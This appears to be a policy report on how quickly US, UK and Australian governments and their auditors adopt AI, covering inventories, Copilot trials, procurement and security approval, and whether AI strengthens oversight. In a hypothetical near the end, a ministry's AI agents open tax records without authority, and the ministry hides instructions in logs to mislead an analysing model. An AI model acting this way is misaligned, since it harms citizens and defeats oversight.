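The 13 largest agencies, with more than 15,000 employees each, listed 76% of the use cases in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. On average, a large agency listed 211, a midsize one 48, and a small one (under 1,000 employees) five. Brookings suggests that small agencies may have less capacity to experiment, as well as different missions. They also have far fewer employees, so a small agency could list fewer use cases than a large one and still use AI more intensively. Five use cases in an agency of 500 would be one for every 100 employees, while 211 in a department of 100,000 would be one for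 every 474.

Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of use cases were pilots or had not reached deployment. FedScoop reports that agencies had retired about 9% of the total. That leaves a little under a third in ordinary operation, though missing data make this estimate rough. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1,818 "deployed or piloted", or half the total, because it includes pilots.

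Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says the same inventory grew 105%, from 1,757 use cases in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, across 56 agencies. Its 2025 total is the same, but its 2024 figure differs, probably because it comes from an earlier release of that year's data. Some of the extra agencies may have reported that they had nothing to list individually.

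### Generative AI before 2025

These inventories include types of AI much older than chatbots, such as image recognition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, therefore counted generative AI separately. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found 32 generative AI use cases at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. The agencies' total AI use cases rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period, so generative AI's share grew from about 6% to 25%.

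Again, many of these were only plans. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, more than half of the 282 listed uses had not reached testing. Of these, 84 were at the first stage, in which an agency has written down a need and some requirements, and 75 were being purchased or developed. The remaining 123 included systems that were in testing, in operation or retired.

About 61% of the generative AI use cases supported an agency's internal operations, for example by improving written communications or summarising reports. Parliaments and newsrooms similarly used AI for clerical tasks first.

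### What a use case doesn't measure

One use case can be a chatbot for a whole department or a research project with five users. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the inventories for the White House, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes use cases differ even more in size. It lists 20 common uses, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating computer code, that an agency may report once even if they occur in many offices.

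Suppose one agency gives 10,000 employees a chatbot for drafting, while another runs 20 small projects with five users each. The second agency appears to be far ahead because it has 20 entries to the first's one, even though it has only 100 users.

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, gave the best indication of how many employees have access to chatbots. He said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. He was relieved that agencies could get current products, because purchasing and security reviews usually leave them with outdated ones. His figure doesn't show how many of those employees used the chatbot every week.

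The counts also depend on what agencies think they have to report. NASA reported 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but told FedScoop that its strategy and actual use had not changed much. It had started including research and development projects that it previously left out. NASA's increase made up more than a quarter of the government's total increase that year. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once, while others did not. In an earlier review, GAO told 15 agencies to update their inventories and make the data follow the guidance.

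The totals can't measure speed either. OMB asks when a use case began operating or its pilot started, but adoption lag also depends on when a suitable tool first went on sale. A system that started in 2025 might use a model released that spring or a method that had been available for ten years.

The largest omission is defence and intelligence. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories, and other agencies can leave out national security systems. As a result, the public can see least about how AI is used in the parts of government with the most coercive power. According to Brookings, the lists also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting programme launched in early 2025.

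The inventories help outsiders check the executive for the agencies they cover. Agencies must give extra information about "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. A Brookings researcher used the published data to find that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. She could not have checked the Pentagon's uses this way.

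### From pilots to desks in the UK

In autumn 2023, 37% of the UK government bodies that answered a survey had deployed AI, with 74 uses among them, according to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). *AI not widely used in government* (Horton, 2024) reports that the survey covered 87 bodies and that 70% were piloting or planning AI. In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, still found "little evidence of successful adoption at scale", as quoted in The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

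By 2026, all 30 government departments in one survey used AI, up from 81% a year earlier, but only 30% had issued a general instruction to staff to use it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*. The article quotes a public relations firm and doesn't describe the survey's method, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The claim that all departments use AI is also uninformative, like the equivalent claim about parliaments.

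The annual survey of civil servants is more useful. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reports 343,961 responses from 102 organisations, collected between 23 September and 21 October 2025. The survey asked for the first time whether AI saved people an hour or more a week:

| Organisation | Saved at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 57% |
| All respondents | 27% |
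| HM Revenue and Customs, and Department for Work and Pensions | 22% |
| Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service | 6.5% |

Anyone who saves an hour with AI in a typical week must use it at least weekly, so if respondents estimated correctly, at least 27% of them were weekly users. The true share is probably higher, because the question misses weekly users who save less than an hour. Among US federal judges surveyed two months later, 22.4% used AI weekly, so British officials were probably ahead of them. The staff of Scotland's courts were far behind both groups, at least in the time they saved.

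Training for civil servants came late. In October 2025, only 28% felt confident using AI at work, according to Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025), which announced a training programme for the whole service. By February 2026, more than 221,000 had taken part, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, warned that buying AI would not make civil servants "magically more productive" without such training, Government Transformation's *PAC urges government to upskill Civil Servants in AI* reports.

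Microsoft's Copilot is the main approved tool in central government, and a few departments have approved a business version of ChatGPT under strict criteria, according to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). Staff also use unapproved tools. David Black, interviewed in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, said many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones, though his remark doesn't indicate how many.

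The government was late with reforms it had promised. In May 2026, the science department updated Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on six recommendations the committee had made in a report 14 months earlier. The department had completed one and postponed the other five, most of them from January to the autumn, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The postponed reforms included better ways to buy AI and a method for measuring the cost of old computer systems.

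### How much people use a licence

Surveys rely on memory, but software logs record what people actually do. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 UK public employees in 12 organisations had licences for the full version of Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives monthly use across the trial. One participant, the Department for Business and Trade, also measured weekly and daily use:

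| Used Copilot at least once | Licence holders | Where |
|---|---|---|
| In the previous 30 days | About 80% | Organisations in the trial |
| In an average week | 64% | Department for Business and Trade |
| On an average working day | 30% | Department for Business and Trade |

Even the daily users did not necessarily do much with it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) recorded an average of 72 actions for each licence holder over 63 working days:

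72 / 63 ≈ 1.14 actions a day

The business department's logs suggest that surveys overstate use of Copilot. In the cross-government trial, 82% of questionnaire respondents reported using it several times a week or more, while the department's logs show only 64% using it at least once. Part of the difference may come from the other organisations in the trial, but people who liked Copilot were also more likely to fill in the questionnaire. Use could be even lower in a wider rollout, because about 70% of the department's licences went to volunteers, who were probably keener than their colleagues.

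Users in the cross-government trial thought they saved 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) made a more careful estimate by surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without licences. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The estimate still relies on what people reported, and the department had no measurements from before the trial.

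The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. The National Audit Office offers a plausible explanation: a few minutes saved on many separate tasks rarely add up to a usable block of time, and a document written faster still has to wait for approval. It adds that the large savings promised have not yet appeared in commercial organisations either.

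The pensions department's trial gave Copilot licences only to central office staff, not to the jobcentre officials who deal with claimants. The trial ended in March 2025, and the next month all staff received a free version of Copilot that could not search the department's internal data. The department published its evaluation in January 2026, ten months after the trial ended and about 15 months after the first users received Copilot. The product may have changed in the meantime.

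### Australia, and private employers

Australia's government ran a similar trial. One in three participants used Copilot daily, close to the British department's 30%, and 86% wanted to continue, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* describes use as "moderate". Training seems to have increased confidence. Of the participants who received at least three forms of training, 75% were confident in using Copilot, compared with 47% of those who received only one, though people who sought out more training may have been more confident to begin with.

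The US, the UK and Australia are rich, English-speaking countries whose governments rely heavily on Microsoft, so their experience may be a poor guide to a civil service that works in another language or cannot afford the licences.

AI use by public and private employees is hard to compare. In late 2024, between 34% and 56% of UK journalists, most of whom work for commercial outlets, used AI weekly. A year later, at least 27% of civil servants did. The lower figure could reflect slower adoption in the public sector, but the first survey counted grammar checkers as AI and the second counted only people who saved an hour. Journalists also write for a living, while many civil servants are prison officers or caseworkers with less use for a chatbot. A fair comparison would require asking the same question of people in similar jobs, such as accountants in a ministry and in a bank.

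### The auditors' timetable

The National Audit Office (NAO) is independent of the government and audits UK government departments for Parliament. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out separate ambitions to use AI in the NAO's own work and to audit the AI that government uses.

| Period | Using AI in its own work | Auditing the government's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Rules and a secure environment in place, use "early and uneven" | Developing skills and methods |
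| 2026–27 | A few priority uses with proven value | A few case studies |
| 2027–29 | Becoming normal for priority tasks | Consistent methods in priority audits |
| 2030–35 | Routine throughout the office | Routine part of audits |

On this timetable, AI will become a routine part of the office's work at least seven years after ChatGPT's launch. It should become routine in priority tasks sooner, perhaps in 2027. The office could move faster than planned, and it says it will need to adapt as the technology changes. But the NAO plans to roll out Copilot between 2026 and 2028, whereas departments it audits were already trying it with thousands of staff in late 2024. The NAO plans to pilot simpler uses of AI before considering what agents could do for its audits.

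The NAO has good reasons to be cautious about AI. A department that dislikes a finding will look for weaknesses in how the auditors reached it, and an invented figure could discredit the whole report. The NAO's pilots therefore focus partly on "defensibility". The office also wants to protect the confidential data that departments must hand over.

Auditing the government's AI is a different skill from using AI to audit. GAO's count of generative AI, for example, required staff to read inventories, check for duplicates and missing entries, and ask agencies which systems were generative. An auditor can do this without a chatbot, given access to the records and enough technical knowledge to ask the right questions. But when a system has made millions of decisions, an auditor who reads a sample by hand might miss a pattern that software would find.

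Even good audits can lag behind what they examine. GAO worked on its review from June 2024 to July 2025, and the newest inventory it used was for 2024. The next inventory listed 69% more use cases across the government.

### Inspectors, regulators and refusals

The headline inventory figures do not show how much inspectors general use AI. A researcher could in principle pick out their entries, because OMB's form asks which bureau runs each system. But the 2024 inventory's 11 topic categories, which ranged from diplomacy to transport, did not include one for audit or oversight, so an inspector general's tool for finding corrupt contracts could be in the same category as an office scheduling assistant.

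Regulators are a mixed case because most of them oversee companies more than the government. The NAO says regulators might, for example, use AI to monitor markets for signs of harm to consumers. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, also supervises banks. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists the bank's uses of AI for 2024 and 2025, but like the other inventories it can't show whether AI helps supervisors examine banks better.

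Inspectors who work inside an agency may also depend on the executive for their tools. The 2025 inventories mention Anthropic's Claude 25 times. Government Executive reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An inspector general whose office relied on an agency's contract would presumably have lost the tool too, for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. GAO and the NAO are better protected because neither is part of the executive.

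No measure of AI use covers officials who refuse unlawful orders. Such an official might use a chatbot to find the relevant law and compare it with the order in minutes instead of days. But the department supplies the approved chatbot and may be able to see what staff ask it. An official who fears retaliation could use a chatbot on a personal phone instead, but could not safely upload the confidential documents that would show whether the order was lawful.

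## What takes the time?

A US federal agency that needs new money and a new contract can wait two to three and a half years for an AI system before its staff can start learning to use it. Budgeting and contracting take up most of that time. Security authorisation used to take about as long as either, but by September 2025 the government had cut the final security review to under 30 days. An agency that already has the money and can order an approved product through an existing contract may wait only weeks.

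Courts and Congress have their own procedures, such as the House's security reviews, which often took more than a year. But they go through the same kinds of steps as US agencies, which have published far more about how long each step takes.

### From budget request to routine use

Suppose the inspector general of a US department wants software that reads every contract the department signs and flags suspicious ones. The office has no money for this, so it has to request some. According to Brookings, federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers. Fiscal years start on 1 October, so a request made in April 2026 brings money in October 2027 at the earliest.

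AI changes a great deal in that time. If the length of task that closed models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated, then over 18 months it grows by a factor of:

2^(18 / 5.5) ≈ 9.7

The office has to request money for a product that doesn't exist yet. It could apply instead to the Technology Modernization Fund, a pool of federal money that has supported more than 60 projects. But the fund requires detailed multi-year plans and generally expects agencies to repay it. Its authorisation also recently lapsed for two months. An agency can skip this step only if its existing budget can cover the purchase.

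The next step is awarding the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases by the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rules, can take two years to award. Approval alone can take up to a year, presumably as part of the two. They said that at that pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation.

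Security authorisation for an online service has two parts. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, reviews a service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Each agency then issues its own "authorization to operate". FedRAMP (2025) reports that its final review now takes less than 30 days.

Security certification can overlap with purchasing. In July 2026, the US Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff that a company can win a cloud contract before it has FedRAMP certification and submit its security documents after the award (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

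Some agencies also want to survey the people who use a tool, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires advance approval for some surveys of the public. According to Brookings, approval takes six to nine months. An agency might have to wait for approval before asking benefit claimants about a new chatbot, though the inspector general could presumably question the office's own investigators without it.

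| Step | Time | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request to start of fiscal year | 18 months | Yes, with preparing the contract |
| Market research, approval and contract award | Up to 24 months | Yes, except for the award, which needs the money |
| FedRAMP's final review | Under 1 month | Yes, with the contract or before it |
| The agency's own security authorisation | No general figure | Partly |
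| Approval for a survey of the public | 6–9 months | Yes, with any other step |
| Training until use is routine | No general figure | Partly, if staff can practise on another tool |

If the office waits for its money before it starts on the contract, the two longest steps take 18 + 24 = 42 months. Preparing the contract while it waits could let the office award it after 24 months, with the security work and any survey approval already finished.

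### How typical is a two-year contract?

The two-year figure comes from one department and describes how long it can take, not how long it usually takes. GAO found that the Defense Department's median time to award a contract or order in fiscal year 2022 was 29 days for those worth $250,000 to $50 million and 255 days for larger ones. The median for the larger ones had risen from 185 days in 2019.

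These medians leave out much of the wait. They are measured from when an agency formally asks companies for offers, so they exclude the market research and much of the internal approval that Veterans Affairs complained about. Some orders also count as taking no time. Under the definition set by OFPP (2021), the White House's procurement policy office, the clock starts on the day of the award if an agency orders from an existing contract with fixed prices and has nothing to negotiate.

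*Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a planning guide from the contracting office at Marine Corps Installations West, counts time from an earlier point, when the office accepts a complete purchase request. It allows 150 days for commercial services worth up to $7 million and 365 days for any purchase above $50 million. On that schedule, the inspector general's contract might take five months, plus the time spent writing the request, instead of two years.

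Contracts were also slow to award long before modern AI. In a sample that GAO published in 1995, computing contracts worth $25 million or more took an average of 669 days (22 months) to award.

British and European evidence is less detailed. The dates when British judges and officials received a free version of Copilot don't show how long purchasing took, or whether British contracts are as slow as American ones, but the government's postponed purchasing reforms suggest that it sees a problem. Parliaments in the EU survey cited budgets as an obstacle far more often than a lack of technical expertise. The shortage of experts that US agencies describe may therefore be less severe in those parliaments, or less noticeable because they mostly use AI for clerical work.

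### What agencies give up for speed

Agencies can save time by using an existing contract instead of awarding a new one, but they often lose some control over what they buy. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities plan for natural disasters. It could not award a new contract in time to meet its deadlines, so it used an existing one. This limited the terms FEMA could add, so it could not require the supplier to test the system after the award.

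The Defense Department can also use agreements that are largely exempt from the standard contracting rules. In July 2025, it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. GAO has previously found that such agreements risk being less transparent and accountable than ordinary contracts. They may help the military get AI sooner but make its use of AI harder to audit.

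The quickest route may be to let an existing supplier add AI to its product. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. The free Copilot in Britain probably also arrived quickly because the government already relied heavily on Microsoft. But an agency that never specified what the AI should do has little basis to complain if its accuracy declines or its price rises. And an auditor can't rely on this route, because suppliers add the features most customers want, and few customers need to find corrupt contracts.

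### Security authorisation before and after the reform

In 2024, the provider of a new cloud service could expect the whole FedRAMP process to take two to three years, if it found an agency to sponsor the service. Final authorisation alone took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 in the next fiscal year.

Delays in approval did not always stop agencies from using a technology. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that some agencies were using cloud services without the required FedRAMP authorisation.

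A July update (FedRAMP, 2025) put the typical review time for agency authorisations, FedRAMP's older route, at five weeks. GSA (2025) credits FedRAMP 20x, a new process announced in March 2025, with cutting authorisation times from over a year to about five weeks, but 20x had authorised only a few pilot services by July.

Two other changes explain the improvement better. FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog, and its board narrowed the final review. Reviewers now check that agencies have the information they need to judge the risks, instead of trying to eliminate every risk themselves. The central review is faster partly because it covers less, and agencies have to judge more of the risks themselves. The 30 days also exclude the time a company spends preparing its documents.

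FedRAMP 20x goes further. It replaces long written descriptions with measurable evidence that software can partly check, and companies no longer need a sponsor. It is still too new to have a typical duration, but its first results give some idea:

- In the first pilot, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025 and reviewed 13 of them. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* blames unexpected demand and a government shutdown that autumn.
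- The second pilot, mainly for AI products and security tools, began on 18 November 2025 and granted its first authorisations on 6 March 2026, 108 days later, according to FedRAMP (2026). The first group had room for only three companies.
- The process opened to all companies in June 2026. By early November, Perplexity had become the first to earn a full "Class C" certification, which is close to the old "moderate" level and the most common type.

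Nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process by then (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a pilot certification at the same level. Agencies that need the highest level, Class D, will have to wait longer, because FedRAMP did not publish its proposed requirements for a pilot until October 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

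The reform itself took more than 19 months from its announcement to its first full certification at the most common level. Even so, FedRAMP says many people in government found it "overwhelmingly fast".

### Approving a product that keeps changing

A traditional security review describes a system as it is on a particular day. This works well for an agency's payroll program, which changes little from year to year, because the description stays accurate. But an AI company may replace its model every few months, and the new model may have weaknesses that the old review doesn't cover.

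Repeating the review for every change is safe but slow. In 2023 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said approval for a significant change took 4 to 12 months. If a supplier releases a new model every four months and each takes eight months to approve, the agency gets permission to use January's model in September, when the supplier has already released two newer ones. If the security team can review only one model at a time, it has to skip some, and the agency falls further behind.

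Many companies avoided this problem by making separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP describes these as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial versions, but they made up nearly all the services it authorised in fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

New rules remove much of this delay. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a company that adds a model to an approved AI service only has to tell its government customers within ten business days afterwards, provided the change doesn't expose their data to a new service. A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, for example by training on it, requires at least 30 business days' notice in advance. An AI agent that opens an agency's files by itself might well require this advance notice too. Companies certified under the older process have until June 2027 to comply, though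 FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) set a goal for most of them to switch by the end of 2026.

These rules could almost eliminate version lag for services that agencies already use. But FedRAMP checks security, not whether a model reads contracts correctly. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no universal tests of AI exist because the systems are too varied and complex. GSA therefore runs its own tests on leading models, partly to decide whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

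An inspector general, too, would have to test each new model to defend the office's findings. The White House's guidance recommends testing on data that resembles the real work and that the supplier can't see. If each round of tests took a month and the model changed every four months, the office would spend a quarter of its time testing. It could test less often by keeping an older model, but only if the supplier kept offering it.

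### Too few people who can judge AI

Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The shortage slows every stage of a purchase, because agencies need these experts to specify what the system should do, choose between suppliers and check what they deliver.

A weak specification can save time at first but cause longer delays later. The Pentagon wanted Maven, which uses AI to find potential military targets in images, quickly, so it started the project without well-defined requirements. Officials later found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance measures before they award the next contracts. FEMA, which uses a system to assess damage from aerial images, did not obtain the rights to share the results with state and federal partners. An inspector general who made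 the same mistake might be unable to pass a model's findings to prosecutors.

Veterans Affairs wanted AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims, but its officials had too little technical expertise to set good criteria for comparing suppliers' offers. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which uses AI to detect unusual network activity, officials depend on experts to supervise the supplier after the contract is awarded. They said that difficulty getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed some of their work.

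Job advertisements suggest how few AI specialists the government has tried to hire. It has posted more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and a little over 1,600 of them mentioned AI, Brookings found:

1,600 / 56,000 ≈ 2.9%

AI listings rose from none in 2016 to about 8% of technical listings in 2024. Their number then fell as the government cut its workforce. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its analysis in April 2026, the government posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

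These figures are a rough guide to expertise. A data scientist may know a great deal about AI even if the job advertisement never mentioned it, and some advertised jobs stay empty. It is also unknown how many specialists left during the cuts. At least a quarter of the AI jobs were advertised from 2024 onwards, so many of the people hired were probably still on probation in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss.

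Agencies often rely on contractors. Where the developer is recorded, agencies built about half of the projects not yet in use themselves. Contractors were involved in 72% of projects in full operation. Brookings suggests that agencies may be gaining the skills to build more of their own systems, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not turn them into systems staff can depend on. The second explanation would be more worrying for a small audit office that hopes to avoid suppliers.

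### Caution and unrecorded lessons

Officials may have to explain to Congress why a tool they bought failed, but they rarely have to explain a decision to wait. Federal technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings it was important that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Instructions from the White House also gave them cover. Without such support, even talented staff may choose the conventional option. Senior officials who like the idea may still have more urgent uses for the money, or no time to learn about the technology.

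Fear of job losses may add to the hesitation. The Trump administration has explicitly linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce, and Brookings suggests this could discourage staff from adopting tools that would free them from dull work.

Needing permission to use AI is a particular problem for inspectors general. A White House that encourages agencies to use AI to speed up services has less reason to encourage its use in finding White House misconduct. An inspector general's staff may therefore get less political backing for experiments than the officials they investigate.

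Some caution saves money. The Army rejected targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licences alone. A senior GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s, when an agency could easily have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it. By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 systems that GAO studied.

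But agencies waste some of this experience. Veterans Affairs tested a system that searched survey responses for signs that a veteran might be suicidal. It retired the system in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools didn't justify the cost. It never recorded what it had learned, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model was poor at distinguishing types of home, and didn't record that either.

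None of the four agencies whose AI purchases GAO studied required staff to collect lessons from those purchases systematically. Agency officials said they had to work out how to buy AI by themselves, and would have liked to reuse contract terms that other agencies had already checked. This is probably one of the easier causes of delay to remove, since doing so needs no new technology and little money. The four agencies agreed to change their policies.

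### Old records and separate systems

A model can only search records it has access to. The inspector general's department might keep its contracts as scanned pages in one system and its payments in another, with no common number to identify each supplier. Somebody would have to link the records before a model could match a suspicious contract to the money paid under it. Getting permission to use the data can also take time if another office controls it.

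Brookings says outdated technology and poor control of data are among the long-standing obstacles to modernising government, but there is no general figure for how many months they add.

The data that reaches a model may still differ from the data it was trained on. FEMA officials expected their damage-assessment model to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. A model that detects fraud well in one department's contracts might miss it in another's, so an audit office that covers the whole government would have to test the model on records from many departments.

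### Running an open model in-house

An institution that wants to run an open model in-house has to buy enough hardware to hold it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has three trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, which is a common way to compress a model, the whole model needs:

3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes

If each AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the office would need at least eight chips just to hold the model, and more memory to process long documents for several investigators at once. Few audit offices own such a server, and buying one would require the usual budget and contract steps. Officials on an Army AI project told GAO that government buyers often underestimate such costs because they think about training a model and overlook the infrastructure needed to run it.

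The institution's staff also have to do work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as installing the model, controlling who can use it, fixing security flaws, responding when it fails and testing each replacement. These tasks require the kind of experts that all five agencies said they lacked. Stanford needs only one or two full-time engineers for its AI platform, but it pays companies for the models.

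Security authorisation may not be any quicker either when an agency runs a model on its own computers. The agency doesn't have to wait for FedRAMP, which reviews cloud services, but it still has to authorise the system itself and has no existing review of a supplier to reuse. However, the model stays the same until the agency replaces it, so the authorisation remains accurate for longer.

A small office could run a model on a single graphics card, if it accepts one up to a year behind the frontier, or use an open model on a cloud company's machines. Under FedRAMP's new rules, a company with an approved AI service could add the open model and notify its customers afterwards, so an agency that already had a contract with that company might be able to use the model within days of its release.

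The office would then depend on the cloud company, which could see its files or withdraw the service unless the contract and security controls prevented this. An institution can adopt an open-weight model quickly when somebody else runs it, but adoption takes longest where the institution most needs independence, for example when it is investigating the cloud company.

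## Does using AI make an institution a stronger check?

AI makes an institution a stronger check when it has evidence and the power to act on it, but too little time or expertise to understand that evidence. AI helps much less when a ministry or company withholds the evidence, or when nobody is willing to enforce the result. The benefit also depends on how quickly the body being checked adopts AI.

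### The parts of a check

To stop an abuse, an institution has to learn of it, obtain the evidence, analyse it, decide what to do and enforce the decision. AI can help a little with each step, but it helps most with analysis.

| Part | What AI can speed up | What AI can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the act | Searching public records and transcripts for warning signs | A leak, a complaint or a duty to report |
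| Obtaining evidence | Drafting requests and spotting gaps in what arrives | A legal right to the records |
| Analysing it | Searching, translating and comparing records | A person who can answer for the result |
| Deciding | Comparing options and drafting reasons | Votes, or a judge's authority |
| Enforcing | Monitoring whether the other side complies | Court orders, control of money and political will |

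Courts and legislatures have serious difficulty analyzing technical evidence. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap": governments need experts to deal with complex technology, but judges and lawmakers struggle to follow what the experts do. Overseers therefore often check whether an agency followed the right procedure instead of whether its decision was sound. During the US Supreme Court's discussions of a technical case about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that AI could let courts and Congress query a large technical record with little effort, and so test the agency's evidence and assumptions themselves.

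### A committee with 60,000 log entries

Suppose a parliamentary committee hears that a ministry's AI agents have been opening citizens' tax records without authority. It demands the system's logs and receives 60,000 entries. At one minute each, reading them all takes:

60,000 / 60 = 1,000 hours

Two staff members, each spending 35 hours a week on the logs, would need about 100 days. With a model they might need 10 days, including the time to test the model and check what it flags. The table adds invented but plausible times for the rest of the work.

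| Part | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the act | 30 | 30 |
| Obtaining the logs | 120 | 120 |
| Analysing them | 100 | 10 |
| Deciding | 40 | 40 |
| Enforcing the decision | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 380 | 290 |

The analysis is ten times as fast, but the whole check takes only 24% less time. Even an instant analysis would leave 280 days.

The time saved understates the benefit, however, because a busy committee would probably read only a sample. Suppose 60 of the entries reveal the abuse and the staff read 500 entries at random. The chance that they miss all 60 is about:

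(1 − 60/60,000)^500 ≈ 61%

Suppose a model screens every entry, catches 90% of the revealing ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 653 entries (54 revealing and 599 not), which one person can read in 11 hours. This takes less than three extra hours, and the committee almost certainly finds abuse that it would probably have missed without the model.

This works only if the logs are complete. The ministry could delete entries before handing them over, or hide instructions in them to mislead the model. Hugging Face had an easier task in July, because the 17,000 events it analysed were in its own logs.

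### When the other side holds the evidence

Journalists had to wait for evidence about Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. Congress set a deadline for the Justice Department to publish its records on him, but the department released more than three million pages weeks late, on 30 January 2026, and still withheld millions of files, according to CJR's *In the DOJ’s Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026).

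AI was useful once the pages were public. Engineers at The New York Times built a system to scan all of them, with tools that group documents by theme and extract text from images, audio and video. But an editor told the Reuters Institute that editors and reporters did most of the work and had been preparing long before the release.

The Justice Department apparently also used AI. Keough (2025) reported in *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions* that unnamed federal prosecutors had told a local news site that the department searched nearly all the Epstein documents with AI tools and used AI in redacting them. If so, both sides had AI, but only the department could decide what to withhold.

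Outsiders who examine AI companies have the same difficulty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic showed the team a lot of unpublished data but kept the right to redact the report. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

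Even so, the access was useful. Anthropic also showed METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A more capable model could not have established this from the public report alone. But METR needed Anthropic's consent for this access, and it cannot make the company act on its findings.

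Enforcement usually requires a legislature or a court. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, found that the state's executive could set up oversight teams and inventories of AI systems by itself, but public enforcement and a right for citizens to sue required a law from the General Assembly. The public could therefore learn which AI systems the state was using before anyone had a new way to stop their use.

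### Measured effects on similar work

No study from 2025 or 2026 has measured whether a court, parliament or audit office catches more abuses with AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments on legal work and on testing AI products.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students (127 of them, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*) to complete six legal tasks with an AI legal research tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. AI raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks and also improved the quality of the work. It did especially well at complex tasks, such as analysing a complaint.

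If the committee's staff became 130% more productive and used the whole gain to finish sooner, their 100 days of reading would fall to about 43. The whole check would then take 323 days instead of 380, or 15% less time. Both tools date from 2024, so current models would probably save more.

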